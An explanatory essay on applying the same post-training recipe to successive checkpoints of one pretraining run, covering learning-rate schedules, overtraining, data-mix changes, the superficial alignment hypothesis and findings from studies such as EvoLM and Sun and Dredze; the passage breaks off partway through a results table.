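# Applying the same post-training to successive checkpoints of one pretraining run

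## Checkpoints, post-training and what the comparison measures

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, which is much shorter, the developers turn the result into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, or teach it some particular task. Most of them publish only the end product. A few also publish copies of the model from various points of pretraining, and with those copies anyone can run a simple experiment: put each copy through the same post-training and compare what comes out. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, believed they were the first to study fine-tuning this way. Because the copies come from one run, they share an architecture, a random starting point and a stream of data, and they differ mainly in how much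 pretraining each has had. (They usually differ in one other respect, the learning rate, and this complicates matters a good deal.)

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining text is split into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Small research models have tens of millions of them, and large commercial models have hundreds of billions or more. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss on a new batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in this process,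 and a base model is a language model after pretraining and before any post-training.

A base model continues text rather than answering requests. If it is asked for three tips on sleeping better, it may list further requests, since lists of requests also occur on the internet. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, includes an example of a small base model doing something similar with an instruction.

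Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, using much the same mathematics as pretraining but different text. Training on preferences often comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning (RL) then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics or coding, it can also score them for RL, which developers call RL with verifiable rewards. A post-training recipe is the combination of data, method and settings.

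*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two short stages then completed the base model: "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and long-document training on 50 or 100 billion tokens. The reasoning version went through SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. The team released all the intermediate checkpoints.

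Pretraining and post-training overlap somewhat. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so the last base checkpoints have already been trained on a little of what post-training covers.

### The learning rate

In its simplest form a training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical training methods rescale $g$ in various ways, but $\eta$ still multiplies the result. Developers change $\eta$ over the run according to a schedule. Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, a brief climb from zero to the maximum.

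For years the usual choice after warmup was cosine decay. With a warmup that ends at step $T_w$ and a run that ends at step $T$,

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi (t - T_w)}{T - T_w}\right).$$

If the minimum is zero and the warmup is short enough to ignore, the learning rate is about 85% of its maximum a quarter of the way through, 50% at the halfway mark, 15% at three quarters and 2% at nine tenths. The developer has to fix $T$ in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the final loss is best when the schedule's length roughly matches the number of training tokens. They also pointed out that the loss partway through a long run is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. A checkpoint from halfway through a cosine run is therefore a poor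 stand-in for a finished model trained on half the data.

The main alternative is the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) introduced under that name in *MiniCPM*. This schedule holds the learning rate at its maximum for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. In their tests on small models, a decay over about 10% of the tokens was enough, but 2.5% was too short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the schedule the emerging standard for pretraining.

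The loss in such a run stays high through the long stable phase and then drops steeply once the decay starts. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by picturing the loss as height in a landscape, where a river runs gently downhill along the bottom of a steep valley. Large steps carry the model downstream quickly, but they also throw it from one hillside to the other, which keeps it well above the river. Small steps let it settle toward the river. On this account, the decay phase mostly reveals progress that the model had already made. This picture is a conjecture, but it fits several features of real loss curves. It suggests that two checkpoints can be equally far downstream and still have quite different losses.

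The choice of learning-rate schedule matters a lot when comparing checkpoints. In a cosine run, each later checkpoint has seen more tokens but also has a lower learning rate, which confounds the comparison. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem for the public checkpoints they used in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. In a warmup-stable-decay run, the learning rate is constant throughout the stable phase. Researchers with enough computing power can also run a short decay from any checkpoint in that phase to get a finished model for that token count.

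### Overtraining

The usual yardstick for how much pretraining counts as a lot comes from the same work by Hoffmann and colleagues. A training run uses roughly $C \approx 6ND$ operations, for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

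The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three possible readings of the model sizes behind the original analysis. The readings differ by up to 15%, but the best ratio came out near 20 under each. Hu and colleagues, however, derived a much higher optimum for their own models. Overtraining means pretraining on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

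Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the proportions of OLMo-1B, an earlier open model whose checkpoints researchers have often reused:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{1 \times 10^{9}\ \text{parameters}} = 3{,}000\ \text{tokens per parameter}, \qquad \frac{3{,}000}{20} = 150.$$

The model was trained on 150 times the data recommended for its size by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Its training used about $6 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 10^{12} = 1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 12 billion parameters on about 245 billion tokens and reached a lower loss.

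It would also cost about twelve times as much to run, which is why developers overtrain on purpose. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) took the cost of running a model into account and found that heavy use after release favours smaller models trained for longer. Meta's Llama 3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues collected the figures for 257 base models. Among dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. A ratio of 3,000 is therefore unremarkable for a 1-billion-parameter model.

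The word "overtrained" is a little misleading because it sounds like overfitting, where a model gets worse on new text because it has memorised the old. An overtrained base model normally keeps improving, but it gains less from each extra unit of compute than a bigger model would. These gains may not carry over after fine-tuning, and Springer and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where more pretraining leaves the modified model worse.

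### Three curves and the patterns they make

Write $\theta_t$ for the checkpoint after $t$ tokens of pretraining, $R$ for the post-training recipe and $S$ for the score on some test. The design then yields a base score, a post-trained score and a gain:

$$B(t) = S(\theta_t), \qquad P(t) = S(R(\theta_t)), \qquad G(t) = P(t) - B(t).$$

The numbers in the following table are invented, and give the percentage of correct answers at four checkpoints of one run.

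| Pattern | 0.5 trillion tokens | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P rises with B | B 30, P 45, G +15 | B 38, P 53, G +15 | B 46, P 61, G +15 | B 50, P 65, G +15 |
| P rises while B is flat | B 25, P 35, G +10 | B 25, P 45, G +20 | B 25, P 55, G +30 | B 25, P 60, G +35 |
| P is flat while B rises | B 30, P 60, G +30 | B 40, P 60, G +20 | B 50, P 60, G +10 | B 55, P 60, G +5 |
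| P falls while B rises | B 40, P 55, G +15 | B 46, P 58, G +12 | B 50, P 56, G +6 | B 53, P 52, G −1 |

When P rises with B, the improvement over time comes from pretraining, and the recipe adds the same amount at every checkpoint. That gain could come from something shallow, such as learning to reply with a single letter in a multiple-choice test, or from a real skill that doesn't depend on how much pretraining came before.

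The case where P rises while B stays flat is more interesting. Guessing on a four-option test would give a base score of 25, so a score that stays there gives no sign that the model has learned anything relevant in 2.5 trillion tokens. Yet the same recipe produces a higher score from each later checkpoint. Either pretraining was building up the ability in a form that the base model could not express, or it was making the model faster at learning the task from the recipe's examples. Both explanations predict the same curves. Fine-tuning the checkpoints on a control task that pretraining cannot have contained, such as a made-up code, might distinguish them by showing whether later checkpoints learn that faster too.

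If P is flat while B rises, the recipe may be supplying whatever the early checkpoints lacked, in which case the extra pretraining was unnecessary for this task. Alternatively, the scores may have hit a ceiling. If 60% is the most this recipe can get from any model of this size, P will be flat regardless of where the ability comes from, and a harder test or a longer recipe might show differences between the checkpoints again.

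Simply dividing credit between the two stages doesn't explain why P falls while B rises. The later checkpoints are better than the earlier ones before post-training but worse after it, so something about them must make the recipe less effective or more damaging. In the invented numbers, P peaks at 1 trillion tokens, and by 3 trillion the recipe leaves the model slightly worse than it was before post-training.

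Readers need to see B and P to distinguish these last two cases, because G shrinks in both. A point of gain also doesn't mean the same thing at every baseline. Sun and Dredze used the relative change $(P - B)/B$ to measure how fine-tuning on one task affected others. On that measure, a rise from 25 to 35 is 0.4 and a rise from 50 to 60 is 0.2, although G is 10 in both cases.

B also depends on the prompt. Base models tend to do badly when given a question without examples, so Sun and Dredze put four solved examples before each question. With a worse prompt, B would be lower and the gain from post-training would appear larger.

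Scores from the same set of checkpoints can follow different patterns on different tests. The target-task score measures performance on the task used in post-training, and the general score measures performance on unrelated benchmarks. Post-training can raise the target-task score while lowering the general score, which means the model is forgetting abilities it had as a base model.

### Brought out or taught

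The question for alignment is whether post-training teaches a model to behave like a good assistant or merely brings out behaviour that is mostly present after pretraining.

The best-known statement of the first view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in 2023. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style of response to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the arguments for it into three kinds. The first is that a thousand examples can be enough to make a base model follow instructions well. The second is that fine-tuning can work while training less than 1% as many parameters as the model has. The third is that a carefully written prompt is sometimes enough, with no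 change to the weights. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more post-training, whereas a little should exhaust the gains if the ability were already there.

Part of the trouble is that "already there" has no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose one. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that uses } \theta \text{ and scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T.$$

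The program can contain fine-tuning data, new weights or a prompt, and all of it counts towards the length. An ability is close to the surface if a program of a few kilobytes can elicit it. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The definition makes presence a matter of degree, and replacing $\theta$ with $\theta_t$ extends it to checkpoints. If the minimum length shrinks as $t$ grows, pretraining is making the behaviour easier to elicit.

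*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against assuming that SFT creates capabilities and RL elicits them, or the reverse. SFT on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and RL that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already did. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies what is in the base model, but objects to calling this "superficial" because it can change performance on hard reasoning problems, not just style.

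On character rather than skill, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Evidence on the other side comes from *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026), which reports that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in base models and emerges through post-training.

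The two views predict different results across checkpoints. If pretraining supplies the Assistant's character, a light recipe should fail on early checkpoints, which have not yet learned the character, and succeed on later ones. If the recipe supplies it, an early checkpoint that can already handle the language should do about as well as a late one. Here too, later checkpoints may simply be better learners, so a rising P would favour the first view but not prove it.

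A lot of safety work depends on the answer. As *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out, concentrating on post-training assumes that pretraining leaves a model fairly neutral. If it doesn't, developers have to care about how much pretraining a model has had before alignment training starts, as well as what was in the data. They would want to track alignability: how readily a given post-training recipe produces the wanted assistant behaviour in a checkpoint, how much it weakens the model's other abilities, and how well the behaviour lasts.

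## Which training runs can be used, and what must be held constant

To study how alignability changes during pretraining, researchers need a run whose developers saved and published intermediate checkpoints, which few developers do. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2023) surveyed open releases and found that newer, more capable models tended to come with less of their training record. Even a run with hundreds of checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of more pretraining, because early and late checkpoints usually differ in other ways too.

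### The open runs

The research group EleutherAI designed the Pythia suite of models for studies of this kind. The suite had eight sizes of model, all trained on the same text in the same order (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The group saved 154 checkpoints of each size, 144 of them evenly spaced about 2.1 billion tokens apart and 10 more within the first 512 steps. It also released tools for reconstructing the exact batch of text used at any step. The suite now includes models as small as 14 million parameters, according to *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025).

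Pythia's 300 billion training tokens are few by later standards, and Liu and colleagues offered Amber as a more up-to-date equivalent. The Allen Institute for AI followed with three generations of models. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, and the third is Olmo 3. The other runs in the table come from *TinyLlama* (2024), Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) and *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss project covering more than 1,000 languages.

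| Run | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Learning-rate schedule | Does the data mix change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300 billion | 154 per model | Cosine | No |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 2 trillion or more | Hundreds | Linear fall to a tenth of the peak | No |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4 to 6.6 trillion | Thousands | Cosine (cut short for 7B and 32B), then linear fall to zero | Yes, in mid-training |
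| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | About 6 trillion | All intermediate ones | Cosine, stretched for 7B and cut short for 32B, then later stages | Yes, in midtraining and long-document training |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26 trillion | 360 | Cosine to a tenth of the peak | No |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 3 trillion | Several, including one at 1 trillion | Cosine to a tenth of the peak | In version 1.1 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2 trillion | 118 | Warmup-stable-decay, with the last 10% falling to zero | Yes, at 8 and 10 trillion |
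| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 15 trillion | Intermediate ones released | Warmup-stable-decay | Yes, in stages |

SmolLM3 has the longest stretch of training in which both the learning rate and the data mix are constant. This stretch is the first stage, apart from a brief learning-rate warmup. According to *SmolLM3 Checkpoints*, the developers saved a checkpoint every 94.4 billion tokens, and 86 of the 118 fall in this stage. They run from about 30 to 2,700 tokens per parameter, which covers most of the range that matters for overtraining.

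Some of the token counts include repeated data. TinyLlama's developers reached 3 trillion tokens in three rounds of training, according to *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Groeneveld and colleagues drew a 2-trillion-token sample, and some of their runs started a second pass over it in a new order, which they expected to have a negligible effect. Biderman and colleagues found no sign that a second pass hurt the Pythia models they trained on deduplicated text.

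### Position in the learning-rate schedule

In six of the eight runs, the learning rate falls for nearly the whole of pretraining. Amber's rate is about 55% of its peak halfway through and 10% at the end. Even a brief decay can have a visible effect. Groeneveld and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for another 1,000 steps after 2.46 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero. These steps used about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the run, and improved both the model's fit to text and its benchmark scores.

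Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured what this does to post-training. They trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, each to the end of its own learning-rate schedule. In one experiment, they compared 1-billion-parameter models pretrained to completion on 20 and 40 billion tokens with intermediate checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They then trained all four models with one pass of SFT on 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. In the table, "16 tries" is the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

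| Model | Base accuracy | Level 1, one answer | Level 1, 16 tries | Level 2, one answer | Level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed 20-billion run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Completed 40-billion run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

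Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints score only about a third of a point below the completed models. After fine-tuning, they solve far fewer problems in 16 tries than the completed models do, and at 40 billion tokens the level 1 score is barely half that of the completed model. The one-answer scores are too low to be strong evidence. MATH's test set has 437 level 1 problems, so the difference between 2.75% and 2.52% is one correct answer (12 versus 11).

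I would worry more about the trend than about the gap.

 

Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, base accuracy rises for both the completed models and the checkpoints. After fine-tuning, the completed models' 16-try scores hardly change, but the checkpoints' scores fall from 11.44% to 9.38% at level 1 and from 12.64% to 8.72% at level 2. Someone who had only the checkpoints would therefore conclude that extra pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. Qi and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison, so part of the fall may be noise.

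The learning rate schedule explains some of the gap between the checkpoints and the completed models. Warmup takes up the first tenth of a run, which is 16 billion tokens in the 160-billion-token run. The checkpoint at 20 billion tokens had therefore only just reached the peak learning rate, and the one at 40 billion was still at about 94% of the peak, while the learning rate for the completed models had fallen to 10% of it. A checkpoint from later in the run would probably lag less.

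Qi and colleagues warn against using intermediate checkpoints as proxies for fully trained smaller models. When the learning rate decreases steadily, early checkpoints probably fall further short of completed models than late ones do, which exaggerates the benefit of extra pretraining and can hide a decline. A constant learning rate removes this bias. However, both checkpoints in the table were taken near the peak learning rate, and their trend still differed from that of the completed models. Results about the checkpoints themselves remain valid, but advice on how long to pretrain should be based on completed models.

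The remedy is to run a short learning-rate decay from each snapshot before post-training it. To test how well this removes differences caused by the learning rate, Walsh and colleagues pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model at four peak learning rates, the highest four times the lowest, and stopped each run at 300 billion tokens. At that point, the runs with higher rates had worse losses. After they decayed the learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens, the losses were almost equal, and average scores on nine multiple-choice tasks ranged only from 62.5 to 64.1.

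A public collection, pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models*, applies the remedy throughout. It starts from 15 snapshots of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on mathematics, taken between 10.5 and 200 billion tokens, or roughly half to ten times the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Each snapshot goes through a decay, then SFT, then up to 3,000 steps of RL, and the collection includes the model from every stage.

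Decaying the learning rate from each snapshot takes far fewer tokens than 15 separate pretraining runs, which would need about 1.4 trillion in all. One run of 200 billion tokens, plus a decay from each snapshot lasting a tenth as long as the training before it, would take about 340 billion. Resuming properly requires the optimiser's state (its running averages of past gradients) as well as the weights, and many releases leave it out. The decay should use the same data mix as the training before it. Decay may itself change how a model responds to fine-tuning, and decaying every snapshot holds that influence constant but doesn't remove it.

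### Changes in the data

Developers often save their best text for the end of pretraining. Hugging Face raised the share of mathematics in SmolLM3's data from 3% to 10% at 8 trillion tokens and to 13% at 10 trillion. It raised the share of code from 12% to 15% and then 24% at the same points. It also added instruction and reasoning data at 10 trillion tokens, when the learning rate began to fall, so comparing checkpoints from before and after that point can't separate the effects of the two changes.

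OLMo 2 shows how much mid-training can raise a benchmark score. Its mid-training data includes 17 billion tokens of instruction data and the training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mid-training the 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the run, raised its GSM8K score from 3.3 to 43.8. On a plot of score against tokens, this gain would look like a sudden late benefit of pretraining, although much of it comes from training aimed at this kind of problem.

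Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, isolated the effect of changing the training data partway through pretraining. They pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens of web text. In some runs they mixed in specialised text from a chosen point onwards, while control runs continued with web text alone. They then fine-tuned the models and measured the loss on the new task and on web text. A higher loss on web text meant more forgetting.

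The benefits were narrow. In the largest model, a mix with 20% code lowered the post-fine-tuning loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. A mathematics mix left the Python loss almost unchanged at 2.175, but lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851 and reduced forgetting. General instruction data did almost nothing for any of the four tasks. A late change in the data can therefore badly distort a checkpoint comparison on one test without affecting another.

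A short derivation in the same study explains why the starting point affects forgetting. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text, $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning task and $\theta_0$ the weights before fine-tuning. After $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

$$J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0) \;\le\; -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k)\rangle \;+\; L_P\,\eta\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{\star}\bigr).$$

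The left side is the forgetting. The sum on the right measures whether the two losses pull the weights in the same direction, and conflict between them raises the limit. The last term grows with how far the starting loss on the task is above its lowest possible value, $J_T^{\star}$, and with $L_P$, a cap on the curvature of the pretraining loss. Specialised data can help by starting the model closer to the task. More pretraining also moves $\theta_0$, so the same reasoning applies to successive checkpoints. But the result is only an upper limit, and it assumes plain gradient descent with small steps.

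Liu and colleagues also varied when code was introduced, from 12 to 105 billion tokens into training, and its share of the mix, from 10% to 80%. Using 80% code gave the best results with an early start, but was much worse than 10% with the latest start. They suggest that a model has a "plasticity window" for taking in a new kind of text. A simpler explanation may be that a change at 105 billion tokens leaves only 23 billion to go, and by then the cosine schedule has brought the learning rate most of the way down. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of how long the model has already trained from that of the size of its remaining updates.

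They also fine-tuned successive checkpoints from a run that introduced code at about 12.6 billion tokens. The advantage on Python appeared quickly, but the advantage in remembering web text became clear only after about 42 billion tokens. The effects of a change in the data can therefore keep growing, so leaving out only the checkpoints right around the change isn't enough.

The easiest remedy is to use a run with a constant data mix, such as Pythia, Amber or the first OLMo, or to stay within one stage of a run like SmolLM3. The table's last row needs particular care because *Apertus* lists different stages for its two sizes, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continues training the original models on images and audio as well as text. Another remedy, which takes more compute, is to retrain the end of a run with only the data changed. Biderman and colleagues did this with Pythia. They made most pronouns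 feminine in the last 7% or 21% of training and found that gender bias fell.

### Fixed and retuned settings

"The same recipe" can mean two things. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same data and the same settings, or they can keep the data and search for the best settings for each checkpoint. If $R_\eta$ is the recipe with learning rate $\eta$, the two designs measure

$$P_{\text{fixed}}(t) = S\bigl(R_{\eta_0}(\theta_t)\bigr), \qquad P_{\text{tuned}}(t) = \max_{\eta}\, S\bigl(R_\eta(\theta_t)\bigr).$$

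Keeping the post-training settings fixed tests whether the same treatment affects later checkpoints differently, while retuning them for each checkpoint measures how good a model each one can become. Suppose that a large learning rate gives scores of 58 at 1 trillion tokens and 50 at 3 trillion, and a small one gives 55 and 59. Extra pretraining then lowers the score by 8 points if the large rate is used throughout, but raises it by 1 if the better rate is chosen for each checkpoint. Both results are correct, and a developer choosing a base model would care about the retuned one.

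Qi and colleagues kept their fine-tuning settings fixed for each model size, while Liu and colleagues, in the midtraining study, searched for settings at each checkpoint. Retuning is closer to what developers do. For example, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for the SFT of their 32-billion-parameter model because they had no theory for choosing the right one.

Retuning also requires choosing which score to maximise. When Qi and colleagues varied the number of passes through their mathematics examples, scores on mathematics kept rising until about 8 passes, but scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at 2 to 4. Tuning for the target task alone could therefore select a setting that harms performance on other tasks. Researchers should ideally report both scores across the whole range of settings, and choose the settings using questions that aren't in the final test.

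### Prompt formats and base scores

An early checkpoint may have learned the answer to a question but fail to give it in the required form, so its base score understates what it has learned. Ettinger and colleagues note that models with little training often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Amber's score on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, fell early in pretraining before it began to rise.

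One remedy is to avoid asking the model to write anything. Groeneveld and colleagues computed the probability that the model assigned to each candidate answer and took the most probable as its choice. Ettinger and colleagues went further for small models and used bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}.$$

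If a checkpoint gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, the result is 1 bit per byte, and if a later checkpoint gives it 1/4, the result falls to 0.5. Both checkpoints might still pick the wrong answer, so accuracy could stay at zero while this measure improved. It can't replace accuracy for post-trained models, because people care about the answer those models write, but it can show whether the base model is improving while its score stays flat.

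### Random variation

Post-training the same checkpoint twice with different random seeds gives somewhat different scores. Liu and colleagues averaged their midtraining results over five seeds, and Qi and colleagues gave standard errors from four seeds for their main results. The choice of test questions also adds noise. GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, has 1,319 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from this source alone. Testing all checkpoints on the same questions reduces the error in the differences between their scores.

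Repeating the post-training doesn't show how chance events in pretraining affect the results. Fifteen checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights and data order, so they aren't independent observations. Groeneveld and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two different clusters and found nearly identical performance by 2 trillion tokens. But they shuffled the data in the same way for every run, so the comparison is weak evidence about other orders. Pythia's eight model sizes also share one data order. The best remedy is to repeat the pretraining with new seeds, which few groups can afford except with small models. Without such repeats, a pattern is more convincing if it also appears in another developer's run on different data.

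### Post-trained scores from completed runs

The main experiments in EvoLM avoid the problem of unfinished schedules because every token budget has its own completed run. The 1-billion-parameter models were pretrained on 20 to 320 billion tokens of educational web text. Each then went through continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematics and 8 billion repeated from the original text to limit forgetting. The models then went through SFT on 100,000 mathematics problems, and some also went through RL with a reward for correct answers.

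Average base accuracy rose from 46.4% at 20 billion tokens to 51.9% at 80 billion, and then only to 52.5% at 320 billion. After SFT, accuracy on mathematics, scored on the most common of 16 answers, rose from about 8% at 20 billion to 14% at 80 billion. The next table gives the results for larger budgets. "Other reasoning" means code, logic, tables and common sense, which the recipe did not cover.

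| Test and measure | Post-training | 80 billion tokens | 160 billion | 320 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, most common answer | SFT | 14.1 | 14.2 | 16.1 |
| Mathematics, most common answer | SFT and RL | 21.4 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics, 16 tries | SFT | 35.1 | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics, 16 tries | SFT and RL | 45.4 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Other reasoning, most common answer | SFT | 24.6 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
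| Other reasoning, most common answer | SFT and RL | 31.0 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| Other reasoning, 16 tries | SFT | 55.7 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| Other reasoning, 16 tries | SFT and RL | 65.3 | 64.9 | 62.6 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the benefits level off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and that more pretraining can then do harm. The harm is small and limited to non-mathematical reasoning, where scores fall by at most 2.3 points between 160 and 320 billion tokens. Every mathematics score in the table improves over the same interval, by 2.5 and 3.9 points after RL, so "level off" describes the base model better than the mathematics results after RL.

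The budget at which gains fade also depends on the model's size. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens scored 11.3% on mathematics after SFT with one answer per problem, slightly below the smaller model's 12.1%. Doubling the tokens raised the larger model's score to 22.0% and the smaller model's to only 12.8%.

The continued pretraining makes all of these curves harder to interpret. For the smallest budget, it was two and a half times as long as the original pretraining, so it may have reduced the differences between the models. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K-Platinum after SFT from 6.0% to 21.0% for the model pretrained on 160 billion tokens. Qi and colleagues tested base models by ranking candidate answers and post-trained models by having them write solutions, so their results show how post-trained scores change with pretraining, but not how much post-training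 added at each budget.

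## Gains from pretraining that appear only after fine-tuning

To measure how much post-training adds at each stage of pretraining, researchers have to run the same test on every checkpoint before and after post-training. Sun and Dredze did this with OLMo-1B in a study released in 2024 and published at a workshop in 2025. On some tasks, trillions of tokens of pretraining seemed to bring no improvement until they fine-tuned the model.

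### Two groups of tasks

Sun and Dredze report gains for eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to the finished model. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on four tasks: judging how two sentences relate (MNLI), spotting paraphrases (PAWS), summarising news stories (XSum) and writing questions (SocialIQa). Each run made three passes through 6,000 examples. They also trained each checkpoint on TÜLU, a mixture of instruction datasets, for five passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

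On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short passage, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off. Fine-tuning didn't improve the score at any checkpoint, including the early ones that scored poorly.

On MNLI, by contrast, the base model stayed at chance throughout pretraining. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%, and the finished base model scored 32.7%. After fine-tuning, it scored 79.2%, and later checkpoints generally scored higher than earlier ones. Scores on XSum and on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, were also flat before fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze conclude that pretraining was teaching the model something useful for these tasks that it couldn't use without fine-tuning.

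They considered whether the split came from test questions leaking into the pretraining data, but the results are the opposite of what leakage would produce. None of the tasks that improved during pretraining were in the data, while MNLI and XSum, which were more likely to have leaked, did not improve. They suggest instead that some tasks resemble pretraining more closely. Picking the most likely ending to a passage is almost what a base model already does, whereas MNLI requires it to use a particular set of labels.

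The fine-tuning differed between the two groups, though. The HellaSwag scores come from models trained on TÜLU's general instructions, and the MNLI scores come from models trained on thousands of MNLI examples. Some of the difference in gains may come from training on the task. BoolQ partly addresses this concern, because it belongs to the flat group and Sun and Dredze fine-tuned only on TÜLU before testing it.

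In the study, the base model's plateau begins near step 342,000 and the fine-tuned model's near step 424,000. The whole run used 3 trillion tokens, according to AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B*, and the study's last numbered checkpoint is step 738,000, so each step used about 4.1 million tokens. The plateaus therefore begin at roughly 1.4 and 1.7 trillion tokens, or 1,400 and 1,700 tokens per parameter. The table gives the average gain from fine-tuning in points, combining accuracy with a measure of word overlap for the writing tasks.

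| Step | Tokens (approximate) | Gain on tasks that improve in pretraining | Gain on tasks that stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 billion | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 73 billion | 4.8 | 14.9 |
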